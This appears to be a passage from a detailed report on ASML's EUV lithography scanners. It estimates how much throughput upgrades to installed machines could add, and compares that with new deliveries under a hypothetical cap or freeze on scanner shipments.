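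The 3800F appears to have replaced a model that ASML used to call the NXE:4000F. In November 2024, ASML described the 4000F as a scanner for at least 250 wafers per hour, with a 600-watt source, 25 per cent more acceleration in the reticle stage and a quicker exchange of wafers. The 2026 roadmap has no 4000F and places the 3800F between the 3800E and the NXE:4200G. If the 3800F has broadly the same improvements, the source accounts for much of the gain. Going from 500 to 600 watts would cut the 3800E's estimated exposure time from 9.6 to 8 seconds. With overhead still at 6.8 seconds, throughput would reach about 244 wafers per hour if the stages could keep pace. Reaching 260 would also require cutting the overhead by 0.9 seconds.

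So an owner who could buy only the 600-watt source might get more than half of the increase from 220 to 260 wafers per hour. It is unknown whether ASML will offer that source for installed 3800Es. Dassen presented upgrades to installed machines and faster new models as two separate ways to give customers more capacity, and he put the 3800F among the new models. He did not say whether an owner could bring a 3800E to 260. The 3800F's new name suggests that it is closer to the 3800E than its old name did, which might make a conversion easier, but a name is weak evidence.

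#### The 1,000-watt source

In February 2026, ASML announced that it had run an EUV source at 1,000 watts. Michael Purvis, its lead technologist for EUV light sources, told Reuters that the source could sustain this power under customers' working requirements (Evertiq, *ASML unveils EUV light source upgrade to boost chip output*, 2026). Teun van Gogh, who heads the NXE line, said customers could process about 330 wafers per hour on each machine by 2030.

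The source power is well beyond anything in production, but ASML has a record of turning such demonstrations into products. In June 2022, van Schoot reported a source that had run at more than 530 watts for nearly seven hours, though without the controls that keep the dose steady. About three years later, ASML was shipping 3800Es at their full specification, with sources of about 500 watts. By November 2024, it had demonstrated 740 watts. If the 1,000-watt source takes three or four years to go from demonstration to product, it would be ready for factories in 2029 or 2030, which fits ASML's own forecast.

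The date for 330 wafers per hour is less certain. The roadmap that Tom's Hardware published after the announcement shows the NXE:4200G at 300 or more in 2030 or 2031, and the NXE:4200H at 330 or more in 2032 or 2033. Van Gogh may have been referring to the first machines, while the roadmap may show a later stage of adoption, but neither source resolves the difference. A cautious estimate is about 300 wafers per hour at the start of the 2030s and 330 sometime between 2030 and 2033.

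ASML could not yet confirm to heise online that it could fit the source to installed scanners. Van Gogh's phrase "on each machine" could refer to new scanners alone, so it does not confirm this either.

Doubling the 3800E's source power from 500 to 1,000 watts would halve its exposure time to about 4.8 seconds per wafer. With the present overhead, the scanner would expose about 311 wafers per hour, most of the way to 330, which suggests why owners would want the source. But fitting it seems difficult, because to use all that light at 30 mJ/cm², the wafer stage would have to scan at about 66 centimetres per second instead of 33, and the reticle stage at about 2.7 metres per second instead of 1.3. If the reticle stage could not go faster, the stronger source would help only on layers that need a higher dose.

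A 3800E that reached 330 wafers per hour would gain 100 over its current 230, or 43 per cent. That is several times the size of any upgrade ASML has published. The future of a delivery cap therefore depends heavily on whether the 3800E can be upgraded that far, which ASML has not said.

#### Gains that depend on a new machine

Some improvements look much less suitable for upgrades. ASML plans new projection optics for Low NA scanners that would pass more than twice as much light to the wafer and allow over 450 wafers per hour. It links these optics to a new "high productivity" platform, a common frame for its Low NA, High NA and later scanners. The first Low NA machine on that platform in the 2026 roadmap is the NXE:4600, which is due in about 2031 and would process 400 or more wafers per hour.

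A chipmaker would almost certainly need a new machine to get these optics, because the frame, the optics and the angle at which light enters from the source all change together. A delivery cap would therefore hold back this gain even if upgrades stayed unrestricted. The effect would come slowly, though, because the platform is still in research and the 3800E can still be improved.

#### How far to trust the roadmap

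ASML's throughput targets have mostly risen between editions, while some dates have slipped. In 2021 and 2022, the target for the 4000F was more than 220 wafers per hour, and SemiWiki expected the machine around 2025. ASML raised the target to 250 in the 2023 edition. The 3800F now has a target of 260 but is due in 2027. The target for the 4200G rose from at least 280 wafers per hour in the 2024 edition to at least 300 in the 2026 edition. Someone estimating future capacity from any one edition would therefore tend to expect faster machines too early and underestimate their eventual speed.

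Dassen said in October 2026 that ASML's main immersion tools would reach 330 wafers per hour from 2027. Immersion tools are DUV machines that print through a layer of water, so the figure does not apply to EUV scanners. It is easy to confuse with ASML's target for the 1,000-watt EUV source, which is also 330 wafers per hour. The fastest new Low NA EUV scanner in 2027 will be the 3800F, at 260 wafers per hour.

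### How ratings differ from a factory's output

A specification lets a buyer compare machines under the same conditions. For the 3400C, ASML describes an acceptance test with 96 fields of 26 by 33 millimetres on each wafer, at a dose of 20 mJ/cm². Current ratings also use 96 full fields, but at 30 mJ/cm² and with a clean collector. These ratings are usually minimum values, so a scanner may run somewhat faster than its rating. The gain from an upgrade changes if any of these test conditions changes.

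#### Dose

The throughput gain from the 3400C to the 3600D depends heavily on the dose. At 30 mJ/cm², throughput rises from 135 to 160 wafers per hour, a gain of 19 per cent. At 20 mJ/cm², van Schoot gives 180 for the 3600D, compared with 170 for the 3400C, a gain of 6 per cent.

The stages probably limit the 3600D's throughput at the lower dose. With 12 seconds of exposure at 30 mJ/cm² and 10.5 seconds of overhead, it should reach about 195 wafers per hour at 20 mJ/cm², but it is rated at 180. If light were the limit at both doses, the ratings of 160 at 30 mJ/cm² and 180 at 20 mJ/cm² would imply 15 seconds of overhead. That is much more than on the 3400C, even though ASML shortened the overhead on the newer model. A chipmaker with layers at 20 mJ/cm² might therefore gain little from a stronger source.

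Many real layers need far more than 30 mJ/cm². In its 2024 presentation, ASML lists doses of 63 to 73 mJ/cm² for printing rows of contact holes in memory chips with Low NA scanners. Assuming that the gain from the 3800E's upgrade from 195 to its full specification of 220 wafers per hour came entirely from the source, the estimated split between exposure and overhead implies that the same upgrade raises output at 66 mJ/cm² from about 111 to about 129 wafers per hour. The upgrade adds 18 wafers per hour at this dose instead of 25, but the percentage gain rises from 13% to 17%. The percentage gain is therefore often a better guide to a factory's extra capacity than the number of added wafers in the specification.

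The same presentation has more extreme cases. ASML puts a Low NA scanner at 52 wafers per hour for one layer of holes in a logic chip, because the dose is 250 mJ/cm². For a layer in a memory chip, it gives 22 wafers per hour, because the pattern requires light from only certain angles and the illuminator can use just 23 per cent of the light it receives. ASML chose these examples to promote its High NA scanners, and a chipmaker would probably look for another way to print such layers. Still, the examples show that a scanner's rating can be several times its output on a difficult product.

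#### Fields per wafer

The number of fields exposed on each wafer can distort a comparison just as much. ASML (2011) announced a hardware and software package that raised the NXT:1950i, an immersion scanner, from 175 to 200 wafers per hour at 125 exposures per wafer. At 96 exposures, the upgraded machine reached 230, because each exposure left out saved about 80 milliseconds. The package increased throughput by 14 per cent at the same number of exposures, but comparing the old 175 with the new 230 would suggest an increase of 31 per cent.

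The same problem applies to EUV scanners making logic chips, which often don't fill 96 fields of the maximum size. Smaller fields require more steps and more reversals of the reticle stage to expose the same area of silicon. An upgrade that speeds up those movements would therefore increase throughput by more than its rated amount, while a stronger source would increase it by less.

#### The state of the collector

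Because the specifications assume a clean collector, an upgrade's effect is difficult to measure in use. Suppose a 3400C's collector has lost 15 per cent of its reflectivity, so that the scanner exposes about 122 wafers per hour instead of 135. If ASML replaces the collector and installs the PEP during the same visit, throughput rises to 145. The factory gains about 23 wafers per hour, of which 10 come from the upgrade and about 13 from maintenance.

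A regulator who allowed maintenance but banned upgrades would have to distinguish restored throughput from added throughput. The machine's rated throughput with a clean collector is a natural baseline. An inspector who instead used the throughput just before the service visit would count ordinary maintenance as an upgrade, and could forbid a factory from restoring lost throughput.

#### Downtime, price and take-up

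A rating in wafers per hour also doesn't account for the difference Van den Brink draws between the time a scanner is able to expose wafers and the time it spends exposing a customer's product. Some of that difference goes to checking for defects and some to requalifying a layer after a stoppage. An upgrade may shorten the cycle without reducing any of this. The machine that coats the wafers with photoresist and develops them must also keep up, or the faster scanner will sit idle at times.

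ASML's roadmaps do not give the price of a package or the number of scanners that have received it. Customers decide whether to buy an upgrade based on its price, the production they lose during installation and how badly they need more wafers. Those conditions favoured upgrades in 2026. Dassen said that customers liked them because they added capacity quickly within existing factories, and chief executive Christophe Fouquet said that customers did not expect their own supply to meet demand until at least 2028.

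## Tests, factory records and company accounts: what upgrades have delivered

In the fourth quarter of 2022, ASML ran an NXE:3600D at 185 wafers per hour, 25 more than the model's rating, at a dose of 30 mJ/cm². Maas and colleagues attribute the higher speed to the more reflective collector. They label the result "at ASML", so engineers could prepare the scanner for the test and had no chips to deliver.

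### How much the collector contributed

The new collector probably accounts for only part of the gain of 25 wafers per hour. With 10.5 seconds of overhead per wafer, a 3600D needs about 34 per cent more light to go from 160 to 185 wafers per hour. If the old collector reflected 41 per cent of the light, the figure Fomenkov listed for a 250-watt source, the new one would have to reflect 55 per cent to supply all the extra light.

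ASML's earlier run at 178 wafers per hour probably used the old collector. Going from 178 to 185 takes only about 8 per cent more light, which is a more believable gain from a better mirror. If so, the collector added about 7 wafers per hour, and the other 18 came from margin the machine already had above its guaranteed minimum.

A customer who received only the new collector might therefore gain 7 or 8 wafers per hour. ASML would also have to release the remaining margin, perhaps through software, to reach 185. Maas and colleagues did not report how long the test lasted or how well the layers aligned at that speed.

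No public record shows whether ASML later sold the collector for installed machines. But most 3600Ds that were running in 2022 have probably needed at least one replacement collector since, and ASML may have supplied the improved type. If so, many 3600Ds already run somewhat faster than their rating, and treating the full 25 wafers per hour as a future gain would count part of it twice.

### The best day and the best week

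Output in customers' factories is lower than either the rating or the test result. Maas and colleagues report that a 3600D first exposed more than 3,000 wafers in one day in February 2022, and that one averaged more than 2,900 a day over a week that June. A 3600D running nonstop at 160 wafers per hour would expose 3,840 a day, so the best day reached about 78 per cent of that and the best week about 76 per cent.

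The record day of 3,000 wafers averages 125 wafers per hour, which is below the scanner's full rating. The scanner may have lost time: at its full rating, it would have exposed 3,000 wafers in just under 19 hours and stood idle for the other five. It may also have used a higher dose than the rating assumes. A 3600D running without a break at about 46 mJ/cm² would also expose 125 wafers per hour, and many real layers need at least that much light.

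The average for the record week was only about 3 per cent below the best day. A breakdown or a long maintenance visit would have made that gap much larger, so the scanner was more likely held back all week by something like a high dose, a partly worn collector or the pace at which wafers reached it.

An upgrade's value depends on what limited the scanner to 125 wafers per hour. If the dose was the limit, the extra light in ASML's test would have raised output to about 149 wafers per hour, a gain of 19 per cent, compared with 16 per cent at the rated dose. If the wafers arrived too slowly, the same upgrade would have added nothing.

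### What the average scanner did

The records come from exceptional machines. Maas and colleagues also give the total number of wafers exposed by EUV scanners, which rose from 59 million at the end of 2021 to 111 million a year later. Dividing the wafers exposed each year by the average of the total production scanners shipped by the start and by the end of that year gives a rough figure for a typical machine.

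| Year | Wafers exposed (millions) | Average number of scanners | Wafers per scanner per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 6 | 40 | 410 |
| 2020 | 16 | 69 | 630 |
| 2021 | 33 | 106 | 850 |
| 2022 | 52 | 154 | 930 |

On its best day, the record scanner exposed more than three times as many wafers as the average scanner did per day in 2022. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the average includes machines that ASML was still installing and machines that customers used for research. But if the 127 scanners shipped before 2022 had done all of that year's work, they would still have averaged only about 1,120 wafers a day each, less than half of what even the oldest production model, the NXE:3400B, could expose in a day at its rated 112 wafers per hour.

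Some scanners did much better. Maas and colleagues count 51 that each exposed more than half a million wafers in 2022, or at least about 1,370 a day. There were 15 such scanners in 2021 and one in 2020.

Output per scanner rose by about 125 per cent between 2019 and 2022, and faster scanners explain less than half of that improvement. Even if every scanner had been a 3400B in 2019 and a 3600D in 2022, the average rated speed would have risen by only 43 per cent. Maas and colleagues also credit more mature machines and better operation by customers. They do not separate the effect of upgrades from that of newly delivered models.

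Chipmakers under a delivery cap could look for extra wafers in the same places. Raising a scanner from 930 wafers a day to 1,370 would add 47 per cent, about twice the largest percentage gain ASML has published for any upgrade package. It is hard to judge how much of that gain is still available in 2026, because the wafer counts stop in early 2023 and customers short of capacity have had good reason to run their scanners harder since then.

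TSMC, Samsung and the other owners publish almost nothing about individual scanners, so all of these figures come from ASML, and ASML chose which ones to show. The most useful evidence would be one scanner's daily output for several months before and after an upgrade, on the same layers and at the same dose. Neither ASML nor its customers appear to have published such data.

### The 2025 upgrade of the NXE:3800E

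The NXE:3800E is the best evidence that owners take up large upgrades quickly. By July 2025, half a year after announcing the factory demonstration at 220 wafers per hour, ASML said it had brought most of the 3800Es in the field to full specification.

Upgrading eight early machines added 200 wafers per hour of capacity, slightly more than one additional 3800E would have supplied at the original speed of 195. ASML did not say how many machines it had upgraded, so the total gain is unknown.

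This was an unusually easy case, though, because the machines already had the faster stages and wafer handler. The owner of a 3400B has to decide whether to spend money on a scanner that is several years older and makes less advanced chips. ASML has not published a comparable statement on how many 3400Bs and 3400Cs have received their upgrade packages.

On ASML's July 2026 investor call, Dassen said that the EUV scanners shipped in the second half of the year would include "all the 230 configurations", according to *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript on the Chinese-language investment site Statementdog. Most of the 3800Es delivered before then could presumably still take the upgrade to 230.

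### Installed Base Management sales in 2026

Installed Base Management sales are the nearest public measure of upgrade take-up across the whole fleet, although they also include service and spare parts. They grew unusually fast in 2026. The table gives amounts in billions of euros.

| Quarter of 2026 | Installed Base Management sales | ASML's forecast for the quarter | Total sales | Share of total |
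|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.5 | – | 8.8 | 28% |
| Second | 2.8 | 2.5 | 9.3 | 30% |
| Third | 3.3 | 2.9 | 11.7 | 28% |
| Fourth (forecast) | – | 3.7 | 14.2–15.2 | 25% |

The first-quarter figure is the €5.25 billion that ASML's *Statutory Interim Report 2026* (2026) gives for the first half, minus the second quarter's €2.76 billion. First-quarter total sales come from MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). The figures for the third and fourth quarters come from ASML's October results interview.

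Dassen said in October that the installed-base business would grow by around 50 per cent in 2026, and the quarterly figures support this. Sales for 2026, including the fourth-quarter forecast, add up to €12.3 billion, compared with about €8.2 billion for 2025. The 2025 total combines sales of €4.1 billion in the first half, €2.0 billion in the third quarter (ASML, 2025) and a forecast of about €2.1 billion for the fourth (Quartr, *ASML (ASML) Q3 2025 Investor Call earnings summary*, 2025).

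#### How much of the growth came from upgrades

In its interim report, ASML attributes the first-half increase of 28 per cent mainly to the growing number of machines in use and strong demand for productivity upgrades, without dividing the increase between them. It credits upgrades more strongly for smaller amounts. In the prepared remarks for its July call, ASML (2026) said that second-quarter sales had beaten its forecast by almost €300 million, "driven primarily by additional upgrade business". Dassen gave the same reason when the third quarter beat its forecast by €400 million, and said that upgrades would largely drive the fourth quarter too.

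The timing supports this account. Third-quarter sales grew 65 per cent from a year earlier, more than twice the growth rate of the first half. Service sales do not usually rise that sharply. Dassen told analysts in July that service grows with the installed base "almost by definition", and called the upgrade business the uncertain part.

Fleet growth can be used to estimate a rough lower limit on the growth from upgrades. Maas and colleagues counted 190 production EUV scanners shipped by March 2023, and ASML shipped another 48 in 2025, so at least 238 had left the company by the end of that year. ASML expected to ship about 65 Low NA machines in 2026, which would increase the EUV fleet by at most 27 per cent. Its fleet of older machines has surely grown more slowly. If the whole €8.2 billion in 2025 had been service, and had grown by 27 per cent, it would have added €2.2 billion. The expected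 increase is €4.1 billion, so fleet growth leaves about €1.9 billion unexplained.

Upgrades are the most likely source of that remainder, but higher service charges per machine could account for some of it. New scanners may also bring in service revenue only after their warranties expire, so heavy deliveries in earlier years could raise that revenue later.

The costs in ASML's half-year accounts also suggest that much of the growth in service and upgrade sales came from upgrades. These sales were €1,152 million higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, but the cost of providing them rose by only €173 million, or 15 cents for each additional euro of sales. Their gross margin rose from 53 to 60 per cent. More repairs and replacement mirrors would have added to costs by requiring more engineers and parts. The small increase is consistent with much of the growth coming from software,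 which costs little to install on one more machine. But a price increase would have a similar effect, and the accounts were unaudited.

#### From euros to wafers

Upgrade prices are not published, so converting sales to throughput requires an assumption. Dassen told analysts that the average price of ASML's scanners has historically risen closely in line with throughput, and that customers got improvements in alignment and image quality for free. If ASML prices upgrades the same way, so that an added wafer per hour costs as much on an old scanner as on a new one, €1.9 billion would buy about as much throughput as a dozen new 3800Es.

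That is few compared with the 65 scanners ASML expected to ship in 2026, but the estimate could be off by a factor of two or more in either direction. Some of the money came from upgrades to immersion machines, which add no EUV capacity. But the €1.9 billion covers only the increase over 2025, when ASML was already selling upgrades for the 3800E. ASML may also charge a different price per wafer for an upgrade than for a new machine. An upgrade saves the customer clean-room space and months of waiting, which might justify a higher price, but it also costs ASML much less to supply.

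### What ASML's managers say about the products

Upgrades sell well partly because they are quick to install. In a video interview that ASML (2026) published with its second-quarter results, Dassen said that "a lot of the upgrade business is software led" and so takes little machine time. Customers get the extra output almost at once.

Suppose an upgrade raises a 3600D's output by 5 per cent. The factory would make up the wafers lost during installation in 20 days if the work took one day, but would need more than nine months if it took two weeks. Owners may therefore accept a small gain from software but refuse the same gain from new hardware, which takes longer to install.

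Dassen did not say which upgrades are software-led or how much throughput they add. He was describing the whole upgrade business, including upgrades for immersion scanners, so the largest EUV packages may still need new parts.

#### Which machines and which chips

On the July investor call, Fouquet said that ASML's upgrades covered every version of its Low NA EUV and immersion scanners, according to Statementdog. Taken literally, this includes the 3600D, for which ASML's roadmaps list no productivity package. But he was describing both upgrades ASML could already supply and ones it was still developing, and some may improve alignment rather than speed. His statement makes a throughput upgrade for the 3600D more likely but does not establish that customers can buy one today.

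The 3600D matters more now because ASML is about to stop making it. Dassen told analysts that the company would finish shipping the model in 2026, with perhaps one or two machines left for 2027. After that, factories can get more wafers from 3600Ds only by upgrading them or using them better.

Its disappearance will also raise the average speed of new deliveries. In July, ASML planned to ship about 85 Low NA scanners in 2027, 30 per cent more than in 2026. Dassen said they would supply about 45 per cent more wafer capacity than the 2026 deliveries because they would all be 3800Es except for a few faster 3800Fs. He presented upgrades as a further increase, so the 45 per cent does not include them.

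Fouquet said that ASML's new scanners would mostly go to factories making 2-nanometre chips, and later to the 1.4-nanometre generation. Many of the upgrades would go to older generations, which also matter for AI. In its prepared remarks, ASML said that chipmakers were expanding 3-nanometre production for the latest AI accelerators and adding 4- and 5-nanometre capacity for other chips that AI products need. A cap on new scanners would therefore affect the newest generation most, while upgrades could continue to raise output of the processors that AI companies were buying in 2026.

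#### How long the demand might last

Fouquet said that ASML planned more upgrade products for 2027 and 2028, and that customers were asking it to develop them faster. An analyst on the July call asked whether owners of a 3800E would rather upgrade it or buy a 3800F. Fouquet replied that they wanted as much of both as possible.

Nigel van Putten of Morgan Stanley asked about the size of the opportunity and said investors lacked information on how customers' existing scanners were configured. Fouquet answered that demand would stay strong in 2027 and probably beyond, but he didn't say how many machines were still to be upgraded or estimate how many wafers they could add. ASML presumably knows how its scanners are configured, but investors don't, and neither would anyone designing a delivery cap from public sources.

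The managers also have an interest in making the upgrade business sound durable, because it is very profitable and they were speaking to investors. An ASML presenter conducted the October results interview, so nobody outside the company pressed Dassen for details of the upgrades in development. The sales figures are more trustworthy than the managers' descriptions because a listed company faces legal penalties for misstating its sales.

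Demand for upgrades in 2026 also owed much to shortages. Chipmakers had too little clean-room space for all the machines they wanted, and ASML could not build scanners fast enough. In October, Fouquet said that even increases of 30 per cent in 2027 and again in 2028 would not meet demand. Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up with AI demand* (2026) reported the shortage.

The shortage of scanners resembles a mild delivery cap, although ASML's shipments were still growing. Chipmakers could not get as many new scanners as they wanted and spent far more on the ones they had. Tammy Qiu, an analyst at Berenberg, suggested in July that more clean-room space would become available in 2027 and 2028, which would normally shift spending back towards new machines. Under a strict cap, chipmakers would have too few scanners to fill that space, and upgrades would remain one of the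 few ways to raise output.

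## A fleet calculation: how much capacity upgrades would add if deliveries stopped

The strictest delivery cap would be a freeze, with no new EUV scanners. If a freeze began at the end of 2026, chipmakers would own about 380 NXE production machines. Upgrading each to the highest speed ASML has published or demonstrated for its model would add as much capacity as 34 new scanners. ASML plans to make about 85 scanners in 2027, so the upgrades would replace a little under five months of deliveries.

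The estimate depends on how many machines of each model exist, which ASML doesn't publish, and on what upgrades ASML would develop if customers couldn't buy new machines.

### The fleet by model

Maas and colleagues give shipments for each year up to 2022 and for the first quarter of 2023. ASML's annual report lists 42 NXE machines sold in 2024 and 44 in 2025. The 48 EUV scanners usually quoted for 2025 include four High NA machines, which this calculation excludes. ASML (2026) said in July that it expected to ship around 65 Low NA scanners that year.

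That leaves a nine-month gap in 2023. ASML's *2024 Financial performance section* reports that NXE sales fell in 2024, so the 2023 total was probably above the 2024 total of 42. The midpoint between 42 and the 54 shipped in 2022 gives an estimate of 48 for 2023, which would put 39 machines in the missing months.

| Year | Total | 3400B (est.) | 3400C (est.) | 3600D (est.) | 3800E (est.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
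| To 2018 | 27 | 27 | – | – | – |
| 2019 | 26 | 18 | 8 | – | – |
| 2020 | 32 | – | 32 | – | – |
| 2021 | 42 | – | 21 | 21 | – |
| 2022 | 54 | – | – | 54 | – |
| 2023 | 48 (est.) | – | – | 48 | – |
| 2024 | 42 | – | – | 34 | 8 |
| 2025 | 44 | – | – | 10 | 34 |
| 2026 | 65 (forecast) | – | – | 17 | 48 |
| **All years** | **380** | **45** | **61** | **184** | **90** |

The split between models in 2019 and 2021 is little more than a guess that the newer model took over about halfway through the changeover. The later years have better support because ASML's managers have said how much capacity each year's machines would add.

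In July 2025, ASML expected its advanced customers to add about 30 per cent more EUV capacity that year than in 2024, with about the same number of machines. If eight of the 2024 machines were 3800Es running at their early speed of 195 wafers per hour, that year's deliveries added 7,000 wafers per hour. The 44 machines of 2025 add 30 per cent more if 34 of them were 3800Es running at 220. The number of 3800Es in 2024 could be higher than eight, but not much above 20, because then the 2025 machines would have fallen short of the 30 per cent increase even if all 44 were 3800Es.

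The 2026 split follows from Dassen's estimate that 30 per cent more machines in 2027 will supply about 45 per cent more wafer capacity. If the 85 machines of 2027 include five 3800Fs, they supply 19,700 wafers per hour, so the 65 machines of 2026 must supply about 13,600, which implies 17 of the 3600D and 48 of the 3800E. Dassen says in Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that the 3600D is ending because it needs its own optics from ZEISS and ASML is using up the last of them.

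About 33 of the 3800Es probably left the factory rated at 230 wafers per hour, since ASML said it would ship that version in the second half of 2026. The other 57 run at 220 if they have all had the first upgrade. With the 3400B, 3400C and 3600D at their original ratings, the whole fleet can process about 62,800 wafers per hour.

### The formula, worked once

The capacity that upgrades add to a fleet, and the number of new scanners that would supply the same amount, are:

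A = Σ (n × g)

Q = A ÷ W

For each model, n is the number of machines and g is the gain per machine in wafers per hour. Adding the products of n and g for all models (Σ) gives the added capacity, A. W is the speed of a new scanner, and Q is the number of new scanners that would add the same capacity.

The 3600Ds are the largest group, with 184 machines. Upgrading them all from 160 wafers per hour to the 185 that ASML reached in its factory would add 184 × 25, or 4,600 wafers per hour. Most scanners delivered in 2027 would be 3800Es, which process 230 wafers per hour, so W is 230 and Q is 4,600 / 230, or 20. Setting W to 160 would give 29, but nobody could buy a new 3600D by then.

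The formula counts every exposed wafer equally, but a 3400B that prints 7-nanometre chips can't simply take over a layer from a 2-nanometre factory. Upgrades that add the capacity of 20 scanners across older factories may therefore be worth less to a maker of the newest chips than 20 actual scanners.

### Three scenarios for a freeze at the end of 2026

The lowest scenario includes only packages that ASML has published as products: those for the 3400B and 3400C, and the step from 220 to 230 on the 3800E. Wccftech's *ASML Sees Memory Chip Orders Explode Past Logic for the First Time* describes the 3800E package as a new machine, but its name, "PEP-E", marks it as an upgrade package.

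In the middle scenario, each model runs at the highest speed ASML has shown for it. The 3400C gets the further upgrade package on the 2023 roadmap, and the 3600D runs at its test speed of 185 wafers per hour.

In the highest scenario, ASML responds to the freeze with upgrade packages it has never announced. It converts 3600Ds to 220 wafers per hour, which would take new stages, a new handler and a stronger source. It also raises every 3800E to 260 wafers per hour, the speed of the 3800F. Both 3400 models keep their speeds from the middle scenario, on the assumption that ASML would focus on newer machines.

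Each cell gives the speed after the upgrade, then the wafers per hour added across all machines of that kind.

| Model and starting speed | Machines | Packages on sale | Best level shown | New packages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3400B at 112 | 45 | 137: 1,125 | 137: 1,125 | 137: 1,125 |
| 3400C at 135 | 61 | 145: 610 | 160: 1,525 | 160: 1,525 |
| 3600D at 160 | 184 | None listed | 185: 4,600 | 220: 11,040 |
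| 3800E at 220 | 57 | 230: 570 | 230: 570 | 260: 2,280 |
| 3800E at 230 | 33 | – | – | 260: 990 |
| **Total added** | | **2,305** | **7,820** | **16,960** |
| Share of fleet capacity | | 4% | 12% | 27% |
| Equivalent new scanners | | 10 | 34 | 74 |
| Months of 2027 deliveries | | 1.4 | 4.8 | 10.3 |

#### Packages already on sale

The published packages could add at most the capacity of ten new scanners. That figure assumes that no owner had installed a package before the freeze, but the packages for the 3400 models have existed for years. If half of those machines already have theirs, the total falls to about six.

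However, ASML's sales in 2026 suggest that it offers more upgrades than it has published. Sales grew by €1.9 billion more than a larger fleet can explain. That is worth very roughly a dozen new 3800Es, which is more in a single year than this whole scenario adds. ASML may already be selling a package for the 3600D, in which case the position at the start of a freeze is closer to the middle scenario.

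#### Best level shown

Upgrades to the 3600D account for nearly 60 per cent of the gain in the middle scenario, but many of these machines may already have gained about 7 of the extra 25 wafers per hour from replacement collectors. If they have, if ASML has dropped the faster 3400C package, and if half of the 3400 machines already have their ordinary packages, the gain falls from the equivalent of 34 new scanners to 21.

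#### New packages

Conversions of the 3600D make up about two-thirds of the total in the highest scenario, and there is no evidence that ASML would offer them. Without those conversions, and with the 3600D at 185, that total drops from 74 new scanners to 46.

ASML hasn't confirmed that it can bring every 3800E to the 330 wafers per hour planned for its 1,000-watt source. If it could, the total would rise to the equivalent of about 101 new scanners, or just over 14 months of deliveries at the 2027 rate.

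### How much the assumptions matter

Mistakes in the fleet count have a fairly small effect. If 20 of the machines listed as 3600Ds are actually 3800Es at 220, the middle scenario loses 300 wafers per hour, a little more than the output of one new scanner. Ten more or fewer machines in the missing months of 2023 would change it by about the same amount. In the highest scenario, a miscount of ten 3600Ds would change the total by the output of nearly three new scanners, which is still small compared with the uncertainty about whether conversions would happen at all.

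The dose affects the result more. At 60 mJ/cm², twice the dose used in the ratings, a 3600D exposes about 104 wafers per hour. If the whole gain to 185 wafers per hour at the rated dose comes from stronger light, the same upgrade raises output at the higher dose to about 127. A new 3800E would expose about 147, based on the exposure and overhead times estimated earlier. Upgrading the 184 machines would then add as much capacity as 28 new scanners, instead of 20.

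ASML's forecast of 85 machines for 2027 is also uncertain. In 2023, Maas and colleagues reported a plan to ship 90 NXE machines a year by 2025 or 2026, but ASML sold 44 in 2025 and expected 65 for 2026. If 2027 deliveries fell similarly short, to 60 machines, upgrades in the middle scenario would add capacity equal to 57 per cent of the year's deliveries, up from 40 per cent. The new forecast looks firmer than the 2023 plan because orders already cover nearly all of it and ASML has raised it once, from at least 80 in April.

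### A single step against yearly deliveries

An owner can install each upgrade package on a scanner only once, while new machines arrive every year. This difference affects the comparison more than any of the uncertainties above.

For 2028, ASML was studying a further increase to about 110 Low NA scanners. If half were 3800Fs, the 110 scanners would supply about 27,000 wafers per hour. Together with the 2027 machines, they would raise the fleet's capacity by 74 per cent in two years. All the upgrades in the highest scenario would raise it by 27 per cent, with no further gains until ASML developed another upgrade. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that ASML is now looking for ways to exceed 110 scanners, which may widen the gap.

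This comparison still overstates how far upgrades would offset a freeze, because many of them would happen anyway. Chipmakers were buying both new scanners and upgrades in 2026, and would presumably keep doing so. If the fleet would reach the middle scenario without a freeze and the highest one with it, the freeze would cause extra upgrades worth 9,140 wafers per hour, or about 40 new scanners. That would replace a fifth of the capacity that scanners delivered in 2027 and 2028 would have supplied.

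Upgrades could offset a milder cap much more easily. If deliveries stayed at 65 a year, chipmakers would go without 20 machines in 2027 and another 45 in 2028. Those 40 scanners' worth of extra upgrades would cover the whole loss in the first year, if ASML could supply them that fast, and about three-fifths of the combined loss by the end of the second. Upgrades could therefore cancel most of the effect of a cap near the current level for a year or two. A complete freeze on deliveries would still slow growth sharply, even if upgrades were unrestricted.

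### Whether the rest of the factory can keep up

A faster scanner increases output only if the machines before and after it can keep up. Raising a 3600D from 160 to 185 wafers per hour requires the wafer track, which coats and develops the scanner's wafers, to process 16 per cent more wafers per hour. A conversion to 220 requires 38 per cent more. Chipmakers don't publish how much spare capacity their tracks and etching machines have, so outsiders can't tell how often these machines would limit output.

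Chipmakers could still buy more of this other equipment under a cap on EUV scanners. They could fill some of the clean-room space set aside for 85 new scanners with etching tools, which serve many scanners at once. Tracks are harder to share because each one normally connects directly to its scanner. The other equipment would therefore probably slow the gain from upgrades for a while rather than block it.

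The fleet also produces far less than its ratings imply. It exposed 52 million wafers in 2022, about 28 per cent of what it could have exposed by running all year at its rated speeds. If upgraded and new machines run at similar fractions of their ratings, the number of equivalent scanners stays the same, but the number of extra wafers is much smaller than the table implies. Raising the fleet's output from 28 to 35 per cent of its rated maximum, through better uptime or more sensitive resists, would increase output by 25 per cent, nearly as much as the highest upgrade scenario.

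### How a freeze would shift effort towards upgrades

Chipmakers that buy upgrades today can also order a new scanner, even if they have to wait for it. If deliveries stopped, an upgrade that now looks too slow or expensive might be their best remaining option. Upgrade sales would therefore likely be higher than in 2026.

They could easily afford it. At roughly $180 million per 3800E, not buying 85 new machines would save them about $15 billion a year. At the same price per added wafer, all the upgrades in the highest scenario would cost about $13 billion. Dassen told analysts in July that ASML bases its prices on value to the customer, and that strong demand gave it more flexibility to raise them. A freeze would make upgrades more valuable to customers, so ASML could charge more per added wafer and still find buyers. The higher prices would help pay for packages that aren't worth developing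 now.

ASML would also badly need the revenue from upgrades. EUV scanners brought in €3.8 billion of its €9.3 billion in sales in the second quarter of 2026, and a freeze would end that income. The company has more than 16,000 research and development employees and around 10,000 in customer support. Its annual report lists the productivity of installed NXE machines among its main research efforts in 2025, alongside the 3800E and 3800F, so some engineers already work on upgrades and others could join them.

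#### What ASML's factories could supply

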